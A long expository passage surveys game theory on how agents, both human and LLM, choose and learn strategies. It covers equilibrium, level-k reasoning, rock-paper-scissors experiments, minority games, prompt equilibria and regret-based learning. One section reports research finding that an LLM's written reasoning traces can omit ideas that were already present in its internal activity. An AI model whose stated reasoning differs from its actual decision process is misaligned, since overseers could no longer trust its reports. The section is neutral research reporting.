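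Under win-stay lose-shift, an agent repeats its last action if the result was good enough and otherwise switches. Suppose that in the entry game with 20 agents and a capacity of 8.5, "good enough" means at least v, the payoff for staying out. If nine or more agents enter in the first round, they all earn less than v and leave. Nobody returns, because staying out is always good enough. If eight or fewer enter, the number never changes. When a game has more than two actions, the rule must also specify which action an agent switches to after a bad result. For rock-paper-scissors, *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* distinguishes between an upgrade, which is a switch to the move that beats the player's last one, and a downgrade, which is a switch to the move that loses to it.

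An agent can also play the best reply to the last round, as if everyone else will repeat their choices. If five agents entered last time, there is room for more, so all 20 enter. They then see a crowded market and all stay out, and the number of entrants alternates between 0 and 20. The number stays the same only if exactly eight enter. In the entry experiments, the totals neither stayed fixed far below capacity nor swung between extremes. This excludes some decision rules but doesn't show which one people used.

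Agents who can see how well others do can imitate the more successful ones. The textbook chapter *Introduction to evolutionary game theory* compares imitation with trying each action once, as in Osborne and Rubinstein's model. In its example, agents meet at random and earn 1 each if both choose A, 2 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. If 80 per cent of a large population choose A, then A earns 0.8 on average and B earns 0.4. Imitators copy the agents who do better, so B dies out.

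An agent that tries both actions will choose B if its trial of B meets another agent choosing B, which has a probability of 0.2. If both trials earn nothing, it picks at random, which adds 0.08 to the probability of choosing B. So 28 per cent of the agents who reconsider choose B, compared with 20 per cent of the population, and B keeps spreading until everyone uses it. Both populations end at a Nash equilibrium, but we could not have predicted which one from equilibrium analysis alone. This is a good reason to model the rule even when equilibrium describes the final result correctly.

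### Reasoning a few steps ahead

Level-k agents think about what others will do, but only to a limited depth. A level-0 agent doesn't reason strategically. A level-1 agent best-responds to level-0 agents, a level-2 agent to level-1 agents, and so on. Suppose level-0 agents in the entry game toss coins to decide whether to enter. A level-1 agent expects 9.5 others to enter a market with a capacity of 8.5, so it stays out. A level-2 agent therefore expects all the others to stay out, so it enters.

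In a group of twelve level-1 agents and eight level-2 agents, eight would therefore enter. Nobody would gain by switching, so this is a pure equilibrium, although every agent is wrong about the others. If the capacity fell to 4.5, the same eight agents would enter, twice as many as in equilibrium. Testing the group at only one capacity could make the equilibrium model appear to fit perfectly.

The standard evidence for levels is a guessing game. In *Unraveling in Guessing Games* (Nagel, 1995), each player chose a number from 0 to 100, and whoever came closest to two thirds of the average won. The average can't exceed 100, so no guess above 66.7 makes sense. If nobody guesses above 66.7, no guess above 44.4 makes sense, and so on until only zero is left. People didn't reason that far. Their first-round guesses averaged about 37, with clusters near 33 and 22, which are the level-1 and level-2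 guesses if level-0 guesses average 50. Zero would have been a poor guess, because two thirds of 37 is about 25.

A single guess can't distinguish a level-2 reasoner from somebody who picked 22 on a hunch. Costa-Gomes and Crawford (2006), in *Cognition and Behavior in Two-Person Guessing Games*, therefore had each person play 16 different guessing games without feedback. Each rule implied its own series of guesses. Of 88 people, 43 made exactly the guesses that one rule implied in at least seven games, which is very unlikely by chance when each game allows hundreds of guesses. Twenty of the 43 were at level 1, twelve at level 2 and three at level 3, while eight made equilibrium guesses. An observer could therefore identify, with some confidence, the rule that about half the people followed.

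Level-k may describe how somebody approaches a particular game better than it describes a lasting trait of the person. Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication*, estimated people's levels in two families of games and found no correlation between a person's level in one family and their level in the other. Knowing that Ann reasoned more deeply than Bob in one family didn't help to predict who would reason more deeply in the other. Levels were fairly stable within one family but not within the other.

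### Rock-paper-scissors and the cycling group

Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, give an unusually clear example of players choosing actions at the equilibrium frequencies while following a different rule. They divided 360 students into 60 groups of six. In each of 300 rounds, a computer randomly paired the members of each group, and each pair played once. A tie paid both players 1, a loss paid nothing, and a win paid 1.1, 2, 4, 9 or 100, depending on the group. Players then saw their own payoff and their opponent's choice, but not the rest of the group's choices. In the mixed equilibrium, everyone chooses each action with probability 1/3, independently of earlier rounds.

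In one group with a = 1.1, all six members chose rock every time after 72 rounds. Each earned 1 per round, compared with an expected 0.7 in the mixed equilibrium. This wasn't an equilibrium, since any of them could have earned 1.1 by switching to paper. Wang, Xu and Zhou left this group out of their analysis.

In the other 59 groups, players chose rock 36 per cent of the time, paper 33 per cent and scissors 32 per cent. The equilibrium strategy describes these overall frequencies well, but it seems to describe individual players' frequencies less well than Wang, Xu and Zhou believe. The share of rounds in which a player chose rock ranged from 11 to 68 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points across players, compared with about 3 points if they had chosen at random. Repeating the last choice out of habit would widen the spread somewhat, but some players probably had lasting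 favourites too.

Players tended to repeat their actions, most often after a win, less often after a tie and least often after a loss. When a was 2 or more, the most common response to a loss was a downgrade. For instance, a player whose rock had lost to paper tended to choose scissors next, which beats paper.

This rule made the groups cycle. A group that played slightly too much rock tended to move towards paper, then scissors, then rock again. Wang, Xu and Zhou plotted each round's choices as a point on a triangle and measured how far the point turned around the centre. Over the whole session, 48 of the 59 groups turned in this direction. Under the mixed equilibrium, every movement is as likely as its reverse, so the groups would not cycle on average.

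The cycle arises because players respond to wins and losses. When rock is too common, paper players win more than usual and mostly stay with paper, while scissors players lose more than usual and mostly switch. Paper's share therefore grows, which then favours scissors. In the model, groups cycle even if players who switch have no preference between the other two actions, as long as winners repeat their action more often than losers.

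| Payoff for a win | Observed turns per 100 rounds | Predicted if players respond to wins, ties and losses | Predicted if players respond only to their own last action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 2.7 | 2.6 | -0.05 |
| 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | -0.24 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 1.8 | -0.75 |
| 100 | 1.8 | 1.7 | -0.81 |

The win-tie-loss model has six parameters, the probabilities of an upgrade and a downgrade after each result. Wang, Xu and Zhou measured these in the same groups whose cycles they were explaining, so the match is weaker evidence than a correct forecast would be. But they measured them from individual choices and adjusted nothing to fit the cycles. The model predicts the same long-run frequencies as equilibrium, a third for each action, so those frequencies can't be used to distinguish the two theories.

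In a later review, *The Rock-Paper-Scissors Game*, Zhou (2016) concedes that the model describes the six probabilities but doesn't explain how players arrive at them. Some underlying learning process may produce them. The cycle may also depend on the format of the game. In a related experiment by Cason and colleagues, each player competed against the whole group. Clear cycles appeared when players could change their choice at any moment, but there was little or no sign of them when everyone moved in rounds.

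### El Farol and the minority game

In 1994, W. Brian Arthur used the example of the El Farol bar to argue that perfect reasoning can't solve some problems. In his model, 100 people decide each week whether to go to the bar, which is pleasant only if fewer than 60 turn up. Any forecast that everybody shares turns out wrong, because if everybody expects a crowd, nobody goes. So Arthur gave each simulated agent several simple ways to predict attendance, such as "the same as last week" or "the average of the last four weeks". Each agent acted on whichever had been most accurate recently. Attendance soon averaged about 60, even though agents kept changing the rules they used.

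Attendance stays near capacity because predictions fail when too many agents share them. When too many agents use rules that predict a quiet night, they fill the bar, the rules turn out wrong, and some agents switch to rules that predict a crowd. This works only if the agents' rules differ. If all 100 predicted the same attendance as last week, they would all go to the bar after a quiet week and all stay home after a busy one.

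In 1997, Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang simplified the problem into the minority game, in which agents choose between two sides and those on the less crowded side win. *Trading behavior and excess volatility in toy markets* (Marsili and Challet, 2001) analyses a version where each agent keeps a running score of which side has been less crowded and leans towards that side. The table applies the paper's results to 1,000 agents with no initial preference in the second and fourth rows.

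| What the agents do | Average number on a given side | Typical distance from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Toss coins (the symmetric mixed equilibrium) | 500 | 16 |
| Adjust slowly, ignoring their own effect on the total | 500 | 16 |
| Adjust slowly, allowing for their own effect | 500 | 0 |
| Adjust fast, ignoring their own effect | 500 | 355 |

If each agent accounts for how its own switch would make the other side more crowded, the agents divide into two equal groups and stop switching. In the last row, the agents' reaction rate is 25 per cent above the highest at which the model stays steady. They overreact together, so about 855 choose a given side in one round and 145 in the next. With four times as many agents, the typical distance would double in the second row but quadruple in the last. The averages are the same in every row, but the difference in typical distance would matter a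 great deal to the operator of a power grid.

Variety matters in the original minority game for the same reason as in Arthur's bar. According to Marsili and Challet, fluctuations fall at first as more agents join, but rise again beyond a critical number because agents start to act as a crowd. Mori and Johnson use similar reasoning about a shared history to explain overloads among LLM agents.

### Rules recovered from LLM agents

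Simple averages can hide a decision rule, so researchers have started looking for the rules in LLM play. *Do LLMs Understand Sequential Structure?* (2026) separates three abilities that a good match to overall frequencies could make hard to tell apart: matching the frequencies, recognising a strategy, and carrying out the conditional rule that produced the frequencies.

*Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) inferred decision rules from choices alone. It compared 411 people with four LLMs in 300-round games of rock-paper-scissors against 15 programs with exploitable patterns of play. Google's AlphaEvolve, a system in which an LLM repeatedly writes and revises programs, then searched for short programs that predicted each player's next move.

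The resulting programs all recorded what moves had earned and forecast the opponent's next move. The program for people based its forecasts only on how often the opponent had chosen each move. The programs for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash tracked how the opponent's choices depended on the previous move, and the one for GPT-5.1 kept a still more detailed record. These three models also won more often than people did. The program for the fourth model, the open-weight GPT OSS 120B, made forecasts as simply as the program for people, and the model's win rate fell as the games went on.

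On games held back for testing, the discovered programs predicted moves far better than equilibrium did. This is a harsh test of equilibrium, though, because a perfectly rational player who noticed an opponent's habits would also stop choosing at random. Comparing the programs with each other is more informative. The program discovered for people predicted the LLMs' moves less well than the LLMs' own programs did, and the LLM programs predicted people's moves less well than the human program did. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues treat the programs as hypotheses about how the players decide, and the human program describes an average player rather than any particular person.

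*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026), a working draft on six sizes of Qwen2.5, argues that a model's size sets its level of strategic reasoning and that this level stays the same throughout a game. In a ten-round public-goods game, people's contributions fell over time, while the models' stayed flat or rose. The models contributed more when the game had no fixed end, but didn't cut their contributions in a round they knew was the last. Teo concludes that they respond to the type of game but don't work backwards from its end.

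Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's output more random, spread its choices in a way somewhat like people's. But people's choices vary partly because people reason to different depths, and adding randomness to a single depth of reasoning doesn't reproduce that. These models are small and old, and the result may not apply to others. Teo cites a benchmark in which 25 models did defect in the last round, and another study in which frontier models guessed about 18 in the guessing game, where people guess about 37.

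Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, so it might be possible to read their decision rule from the text. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) describes a test of how far this works with one 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The model played 250 games of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against five fixed strategies. After each sentence of its reasoning, the researchers measured which strategy the model identified as its opponent's and which action it would choose.

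The belief usually settled before the choice of action, which settled only near the end of the reasoning. The belief typically settled 29 per cent of the way through against an opponent that always defected, and 88 per cent of the way through against tit-for-tat, which copies the model's last move. Removing some sentences from the reasoning also changed what the model was likely to write later, so at least part of the text affected the outcome.

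However, the reasoning was not a complete record. In one round, the idea of exploitation was detectable in the model's internal activity about 600 tokens (words or parts of words) before it appeared in the text. The model could also choose well without identifying its opponent correctly. It identified a randomly playing opponent only 26 per cent of the time, yet it gave the best action, defection, an average probability of 87 per cent. Against tit-for-tat, it often mistook retaliation for constant defection and kept defecting. In nearly 95 per cent of the tit-for-tat rounds that ended with the wrong identification, the right one had appeared earlier in the reasoning.

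Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, found a weaker connection between belief and action. They trained simple statistical readouts to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the internal activity of three open-weight models. In four of five tests, the readouts were more accurate than the models' answers when asked directly. Playing the best response to the beliefs in these readouts would have raised the models' payoffs in about 95 per cent of games. However, the models may not be able to use all the information that a readout detects.

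The prompts may partly explain the difference from the DeepSeek result. In the repeated matrix games, Sobotka and colleagues told the models to answer with a single letter, which left no room for written reasoning. In Akata and colleagues' Battle of the Sexes, GPT-4 similarly acted on its prediction only after the prompt made it state the prediction first. A model's account of its reasoning is therefore useful evidence about its decision rule, but only its choices can confirm that it follows the rule.

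### Too many rules

An economist can work out a Nash equilibrium from the payoffs alone, but the payoffs don't determine which decision rule an agent follows, and there are endlessly many possible rules. A researcher who may choose any of them after seeing the data can explain almost anything, much as quantal response equilibrium can fit almost anything when the researcher is free to choose the error distribution.

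Decision rules also change with the situation. In Wang, Xu and Zhou's experiment, players repeated their previous move less often as the prize for winning rose. Zhou expects win-stay behaviour to be much weaker when the same two people play each other every round, because each could learn to exploit the other's habits. A rule estimated in one setting could therefore fail when the payoffs change, which is often when a forecast is needed. *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026) uses a design that can detect such changes, with 40 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against each of three programs that reason at different levels.

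Proponents reply that researchers can estimate a rule on some data and test it on other data, as Erev and Roth did in 1998. They collected experiments of at least 100 rounds on games with a single, mixed equilibrium, and predicted each experiment using parameters estimated from the others. The reinforcement rule still predicted play better than equilibrium did. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues also tested their programs on held-out games and report that the programs were robust to changes in the payoffs, but all the games were versions of rock-paper-scissors.

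This answers the objection that rules can fit anything, but a rule can succeed without describing individuals. Erev and Roth mainly predicted how average choice frequencies changed over time, and a reinforcement rule could do that well even if no member of the group used it. Georganas, Healy and Weber tried to carry individuals' levels over to new games and failed. An AI agent's rule may be even less stable, since a new prompt or model version can change it. But researchers can test the same version of an agent on thousands of new games before anyone deploys it, which they can't do with a person.

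## Equilibrium among the people and firms that choose the agents

An agent that follows a fixed rule doesn't respond to incentives, but the person who chose the rule may. A firm can replace a bidding program that loses money, and a user can rewrite the prompt of an assistant that gives too much away. On this view, the players are the deployers, who select, train or prompt the agents, and the equilibrium is among their choices. The agents don't have to optimise within the game, or even have information about the other players.

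### Building a game from simulations

Deployers' payoffs are usually too complicated to write down as a formula, so empirical game-theoretic analysis estimates them by simulation. *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) explains the method with an auction in which three bidders compete for three goods, sold one after another. The highest bidder for each good wins it and pays its own bid. Each bidder uses a program that calculates how much the next good would add to the value of the goods the bidder has already won, and bids a fixed fraction of that amount. The program ignores the auctions still to come.

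The analyst begins with a list of candidate policies, here the fractions 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and simulates every combination. Because the bidders are interchangeable, there are only ten combinations. Wellman and colleagues ran each one 10,000 times and averaged the payoffs. The table shows what a deployer earns with each policy, given the policies of the other two.

| Policies of the other two deployers | Own policy 0.3 | Own policy 0.5 | Own policy 0.7 |
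|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 and 0.3 | 51.5 | 44.2 | 28.9 |
| 0.3 and 0.5 | 44.7 | 40.9 | 27.0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 39.8 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 36.9 | 36.8 | 25.6 |
| 0.5 and 0.7 | 32.0 | 33.3 | 23.9 |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 28.0 | 29.9 | 22.0 |

In the table, a fraction of 0.7 always gives the lowest payoff, so no deployer should choose it. Once 0.7 is ruled out, 0.3 gives the highest payoff in every remaining row. In the only equilibrium, all three deployers choose 0.3 and each gets a payoff of 51.5.

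One of these comparisons is very close. When the other two deployers use 0.5, a deployer earns 36.9 with 0.3 and 36.8 with 0.5. If sampling error had reversed the order, the table would have had a second equilibrium, with everyone at 0.5. In a test on 100 random auction games, Wellman and colleagues found many such spurious equilibria with 100 simulations per combination, and fewer with more simulations.

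The result also depends on the number of deployers. With five bidders, a deployer earns 37.6 if everyone uses 0.3, but 39.2 if it alone switches to 0.5. Larger games soon become too big to simulate in full, since 20 deployers choosing among ten policies can produce about ten million combinations. But to test whether everyone using a given policy is an equilibrium, the analyst needs to simulate only that combination and the nine in which one deployer switches.

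The last step is to add new policies and solve the game again. A deployer who uses a fraction of 0.4 earns 50.5 against two who use 0.3, so the equilibrium still holds when 0.4 is added. But against those opponents the payoff rises steadily as the fraction falls from 0.7 to 0.3, so a fraction below 0.3 is the obvious policy to add next.

In 2017, Lanctot and colleagues at DeepMind automated this step with policy-space response oracles (PSRO). The method finds an equilibrium of the current table, trains a new policy to do well against that equilibrium mix, adds the policy to the list and repeats. Suppose the list for rock-paper-scissors starts with only rock. Training finds paper, which beats rock. With rock and paper on the list, the equilibrium is for everyone to play paper, and training then finds scissors. With all three on the list, the equilibrium is a third of each, and no new policy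 can do better. In more complicated games, training may also stop finding improvements because the training method isn't good enough, so a policy that does better against the final equilibrium may still exist.

### What a mix of policies means

The auction above has an equilibrium in which every deployer makes the same definite choice. Wellman and colleagues also analyse a smaller auction with two bidders, two goods and the fractions 0.3 and 0.7. Its only symmetric equilibrium, as estimated from 20 simulations per combination, gives 0.3 a probability of 0.35. (They could calculate the true payoffs of this game exactly, and found that a deployer would gain only 0.01 by departing from the estimated equilibrium.)

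A 35 per cent share for the low-bidding program could mean that 35 per cent of deployers always use it, or that each deployer picks a program at random before each auction. There must also be equilibria in which one of the two deployers always uses the program that bids 0.3 and the other always uses the one that bids 0.7, because each policy is the best response to the other. So the question of whether an equilibrium describes individuals or a population also applies to the deployers. In either case, a given program bids the same fraction every time.

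The population reading seems more natural for most deployment decisions, because a firm that keeps one program running for a year has few chances to randomise.

Alpha-rank, which Omidshafiei and colleagues introduced in 2019, ranks policies by population dynamics instead of looking for a Nash equilibrium. It assumes a population whose members all use one policy. Occasionally a member tries another policy, which either takes over or dies out. The better the new policy does against the current one, the more likely it is to take over. A policy's score is the long-run share of time the population spends using it. In rock-paper-scissors, the population keeps cycling and each policy scores a third.

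Wellman and colleagues show a ranking of 56 versions of the chess program AlphaZero, saved at different stages of training. The version saved 99.4 per cent of the way through training ranked first, with a score of 0.39, but the version saved at 86.4 per cent ranked above several later ones. Such a ranking avoids the problem of choosing among several equilibria, but it does not predict which policy a particular deployer will use.

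### Equilibrium over prompts

The deployer of an LLM agent often chooses little more than a prompt. *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* (Zhu, 2025) defines an equilibrium for this case. Each player picks a prompt from a set, and a fixed model turns the prompt into probabilities over actions. The prompts are in equilibrium if neither player would expect to earn more by switching to another prompt in its set. By Nash's theorem, an equilibrium always exists when the sets are finite, though the players may have to randomise among prompts.

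Suppose two users play matching pennies through a model biased towards heads. Each user can choose between two prompts, one that makes the model show heads 90 per cent of the time and one that makes it show heads 60 per cent of the time. The user who wins when the coins match does best with the first prompt, and the user who wins when they differ does best with the second. Neither can gain by changing prompts, so the users are in equilibrium. Their agents are far from equilibrium, because the user with the second prompt wins 42 per cent of rounds but would win 90 per cent if its agent always showed tails. Neither prompt produces that behaviour.

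Zhu proves that, against a fixed opponent, the best available prompt never yields a higher payoff than the best unrestricted strategy. Adding prompts can only help against such an opponent, but in a game it can also hurt, because the opponent may respond to the larger set of prompts.

A prompt equilibrium therefore depends heavily on which prompts the modeller includes. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) make a similar objection to models in which LLMs choose among a few tones or rhetorical styles, since the equilibria may not hold if other options were allowed. In their own model, each LLM runs a social media account and chooses how much weight to give the views of different human groups. It gains from appealing to large groups, and loses from resembling other accounts or combining inconsistent views.

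If two accounts address a public split into groups of 80 and 20 per cent, and the reward for audience size has twice the weight of the penalty for resemblance, both accounts ignore the smaller group in equilibrium. Wang and colleagues call this political exclusion. They treat the LLMs as the players, but their equations would be the same if the accounts' owners chose the weights, so the equations alone can't show which of the two are the players.

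### Providers that advise many users

Many users may rely on the same few models, so Shaki, Hartman and colleagues (2026), in *Who Is Really Playing?*, treat the providers of guidance as the players. Each provider instructs its clients, who follow the instructions, and its payoff is its clients' total payoff. If each provider advises clients in only one role, such as only buyers or only sellers, the overall frequencies of actions in the providers' equilibria are exactly those of the ordinary game's Nash equilibria. New outcomes can appear when the same provider advises clients on both sides of an interaction.

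Their first example is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which two cooperators get -2 each and two defectors get -4 each. If only one player cooperates, the cooperator gets -5 and the defector gets 0. One provider advises 90 per cent of the clients in each role, and another advises the rest. In the only equilibrium, the large provider tells its clients to cooperate, because they mostly meet each other, and the small provider tells its clients to defect. The large provider's clients get -2.3 on average, and the small provider's clients get -0.4. With these payoffs, the same pattern is an equilibrium whenever the large provider has more than 60 per cent of the clients.

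The clients are not in equilibrium, because any one client of the large provider could raise its expected payoff from -2.3 to -0.4 by ignoring the advice and defecting, or by moving to the small provider. Shaki and colleagues assume that clients do neither. They cite evidence that people often follow AI advice even against their own judgement, and recognise that letting clients switch would change the model. Software clients may follow the advice more reliably than people, but their owners could still switch providers.

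A larger share is not always a disadvantage. In a game that rewards choosing the same action as the majority, the larger of two providers does better. In another of Shaki and colleagues' examples, the medium-sized of three providers does best. Ten players each choose a number from 1 to 100, and those whose number was chosen by exactly four players share a prize of 100. The large provider advises five players, the medium provider four and the small provider one.

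In the paper's equilibrium, the medium provider picks a number at random and gives it to all four of its clients. The large provider does the same for four of its clients and gives the fifth a different number. Usually both groups of four win and split the prize, so each group gets 50. Each of the medium provider's clients then gets 12.5, but the large provider's clients average only 10 because the fifth gets nothing. With occasional clashes included, the average per client is 9.998 for the large provider, 12.25 for the medium provider and zero for the small one.

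These are predictions for a single round. When the same providers meet repeatedly and care enough about the future, Shaki and colleagues prove that almost any feasible set of payoffs can be sustained approximately, as long as each provider gets more than the minimum the others could force on it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the providers could sustain cooperation by punishing defection. They would first have to find out who had defected, which is difficult because they see how often clients take each action but not which provider advised which client. The proof solves this with a complicated system of random tests. But because the theory allows so many outcomes, it is little help in predicting which one will occur.

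Shaki and colleagues say that their paper makes no empirical claim about current deployments. Online advertising is perhaps the closest existing case. Advertisers set budgets and goals, and a platform chooses their bids. One platform may bid for several advertisers who want the same slot.

### Strategies that LLMs write and users copy

Deployers could also reach an equilibrium by copying whatever works for others, without analysing the game. Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) simulated this process in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*. They asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a 1,000-round Prisoner's Dilemma, then converted the strategies into computer programs. Each of 12 players had one of the three attitudes and drew a random strategy of that type for every match. After each tournament, a copy of one player replaced another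 player chosen at random, and higher earners were more likely to be copied. The tournaments continued until all 12 players had the same attitude.

The table gives the average payoff per round to the row player for two of ChatGPT-4o's attitudes.

| | Against aggressive | Against cooperative |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1.81 | 2.09 |
| Cooperative | 1.55 | 3.00 |

Each attitude is the best response to itself, so there is one equilibrium in which everyone is aggressive and another in which everyone is cooperative. There is also a mixed equilibrium with 78 per cent aggressive players. After a disturbance, selection would push the population further from this mix, whereas in the two-bidder auction it would push the population back. This is because aggressive strategies earn more than cooperative ones when they make up over 78 per cent of the population, and less when they make up below that.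 The mix is a Nash equilibrium, but it is useless as a forecast of what users will choose.

When the 12 players started with equal numbers of each attitude, the ChatGPT-4o population became entirely aggressive in 14 per cent of runs, compared with the 33 per cent expected if players had copied each other without regard to payoffs. When eight of the 12 started out aggressive, the population became entirely aggressive in 66 per cent of runs, almost exactly the 67 per cent expected by chance, because aggressive and cooperative players earned nearly the same in that starting population. An aggressive player's average payoffs against the other 11 players add up to 21.37, and a cooperative player's add up to 21.38.

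*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the experiment with four newer models and three prompt styles. When the attitudes started in equal numbers, cooperation was the most common result for ten of the 12 model and prompt combinations, and the neutral attitude narrowly came first for the other two. When Gemini 2.5 Flash populations started with eight aggressive players and actions were subject to some random errors, they became entirely aggressive in up to 77 per cent of runs. The result therefore depends on the model, the prompt and the starting population, even when the game is the same.

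Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) came closer to modelling deployers in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. They simulated 512 users who each chose one of three small models and told it to be either selfish or collective. Users played in groups, compared payoffs with a random peer, and sometimes copied the peer's model and instruction. The table shows averages near the end of 2,000 generations. Welfare ranges from 0 per cent (the worst possible total payoff) to 100 per cent (the best).

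| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

When groups are small, some consist entirely of collective users by chance, and their success encourages others to copy them. This rarely happens in groups of 64. Punishing one selfish player is also harder in a large group than in the two-player games of the earlier experiments, which may be why those experiments found more cooperation.

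Changes over generations aren't always due to selection. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024), the better half of a group of LLM agents survived each generation and advised newcomers. Cooperation rose among agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell among those running on GPT-4o. But the newcomers wrote new strategies, so a model's tendency to revise strategies in one direction could have produced the same trend. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a better design, with a neutral condition for comparison. Its agents also don't know the market's rules, so any improvement under selection can't come from their reasoning about the market.

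### Whether deployers behave like players

None of these studies has data on how real deployers choose and replace their agents. The Trading Agent Competition did involve real designers, since research groups entered their own programs in its simulated markets. According to Wellman and colleagues, an empirical game analysis helped explain why the 2003 supply-chain tournament was prone to ruinous price cutting. That is evidence about how the designs interacted, but it doesn't show that the designers had reached an equilibrium.

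To reach an equilibrium deliberately, deployers have to know roughly what the alternatives would earn, which can be difficult to find out. In the three-bidder auction, a deployer who uses 0.4 when the others use 0.3 loses only about 2 per cent of its payoff, and would have to notice this loss even though payoffs vary from auction to auction. A single simulation of the supply-chain game took seven hours of processor time. An advertising platform that bids in billions of auctions a day can probably compare policies well enough, but somebody who uses an assistant to negotiate a few purchases a year almost certainly can't.

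Deployers also have to act on what they learn, though their response can be weak. In the simulation with 512 users, a user copied a peer with equal payoffs half the time, and copied one whose payoff was higher by a tenth of the possible range only 52.5 per cent of the time. Selfish instructions still came to dominate the large groups, but 2,000 generations would take 38 years if users reconsidered their choice every week. Willis and colleagues make no claim about how quickly real users would reach this outcome, and they acknowledge that the model assumes users can see each other's payoffs and leaves out brand loyalty and switching costs.

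People also rarely choose a model for just one game. A firm may choose a model for its price, speed or coding ability and also use it to bid in auctions. That choice could be the best one overall without being a best response in the auction. Equilibrium analysis of the auction would fit better if the firm chose a separate prompt or bidding policy for it.

Deployers can reach an equilibrium only among the options they have, even if they compare carefully and respond quickly. The 512 simulated users had six options, and no new model appeared in 2,000 generations. Real developers release new models every few months. If a new model earned more against the current mix, deployers would have a reason to change again, perhaps before they had finished adjusting to the previous options.

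## Whether learning brings agents to equilibrium or only their averages

Deployers who reconsider their choice of agent once or twice a year may never reach an equilibrium. An agent that adjusts its behaviour after every round has far more chances to learn, but its current behaviour can end up somewhere different from its average over all the rounds so far.

### Regret and coarse correlated equilibrium

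An agent's regret is how much more it would have earned by always playing its best single action in hindsight, with everyone else's actions unchanged. Suppose two players play 100 rounds of matching pennies for a stake of 1. The first player wins a round when the coins match, and wins 50 rounds, so it breaks even. If the opponent showed heads 60 times, the first player would have earned 20 by always showing heads, so its regret is 20, or 0.2 per round. A learning rule has vanishing regret if its regret per round goes to zero over time, whatever the other agents do. Several simple rules have this property, and an agent can follow them without knowing anyone else's payoffs.

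If every agent's regret per round approaches zero, the frequencies with which they play each combination of actions approach the set of coarse correlated equilibria. A coarse correlated equilibrium assigns a probability to each combination of actions so that no agent would gain on average by committing in advance to one fixed action while the others carried on as before. An agent's regret per round is the most it could gain on average by committing to one action against the recorded frequencies. If that is close to zero for every agent, the frequencies are close to a coarse correlated equilibrium.

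In a Nash equilibrium the agents choose independently, whereas in a coarse correlated equilibrium their choices can be linked. Suppose 20 agents in an entry game with a capacity of 8.5 take turns to enter, eight at a time. Each earns v + 0.2r on average. An agent that always entered would earn only v - 0.1r, because in 60 per cent of rounds it would be the ninth entrant. The agents have no regret, but anyone who knows the rota can predict every choice. (A correlated equilibrium, without the "coarse", also requires that an agent can't gain by changing its action after learning which one it is supposed to take. With only two actions, the two concepts coincide.)

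Vanishing regret therefore implies little about individuals, but in the entry game it nearly determines the average number of entrants. Let m be the number of entrants in a round and M its average over many rounds. In each round, the agents together earn m(c - m)r more than they would by staying out. If no agent would have done better by always staying out, the average of m(c - m) can't be negative, which requires M ≤ c. If no agent would have done better by always entering, the average of m(c - m) must be at least N(c - 1) - (N - 1)M, which requires M ≥ c - 1. The same limits, c - 1 and c, hold for Nash equilibria.

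The result is also robust. With 20 agents and a capacity of 8.5, even a regret of 0.2r per agent per round would keep the average between 7.2 and 9.0 entrants. Low regret explains the totals in the entry experiments better than Nash equilibrium does, because it assumes much less. It requires only that players avoid doing much worse than they would have done with a fixed action, whereas Nash equilibrium requires them to choose independently and play best responses.

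### Averages in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' average strategies approach equilibrium if each player's regret per round approaches zero. Suppose the first player has earned an average of g per round and neither player's regret per round exceeds a small amount ε. No single action would have earned the first player more than g + ε per round against the second player's average strategy, so the second player's average strategy limits the first player to at most g + ε. By the same argument, the first player's average strategy guarantees at least g - ε. Each average strategy is therefore within 2ε of the best guarantee that player can achieve, and the pair approaches a Nash equilibrium as ε shrinks.

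This argument applies only to the averages. Under multiplicative weights, a standard learning rule, the current strategies can be quite different from the averages. After each round, an agent multiplies the probability of each action by exp(ηu), where u is the payoff the action would have had and η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. The regret per round vanishes if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate.

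In matching pennies with a step size of 0.5, the player who wants the coins to match starts by showing heads with probability 0.6, and the opponent starts at 0.5. Tails would have earned the opponent 0.2 on average and heads -0.2, so the opponent's probability of heads falls to 0.45. The first player now has a reason to move towards tails, and the two start to chase each other. The table shows the first player's strategy at the start and at its next four turning points.

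| Round | Probability of heads | Average probability so far | What an informed opponent could win in that round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.71 |
| 24 | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.92 |
| 35 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.99 |

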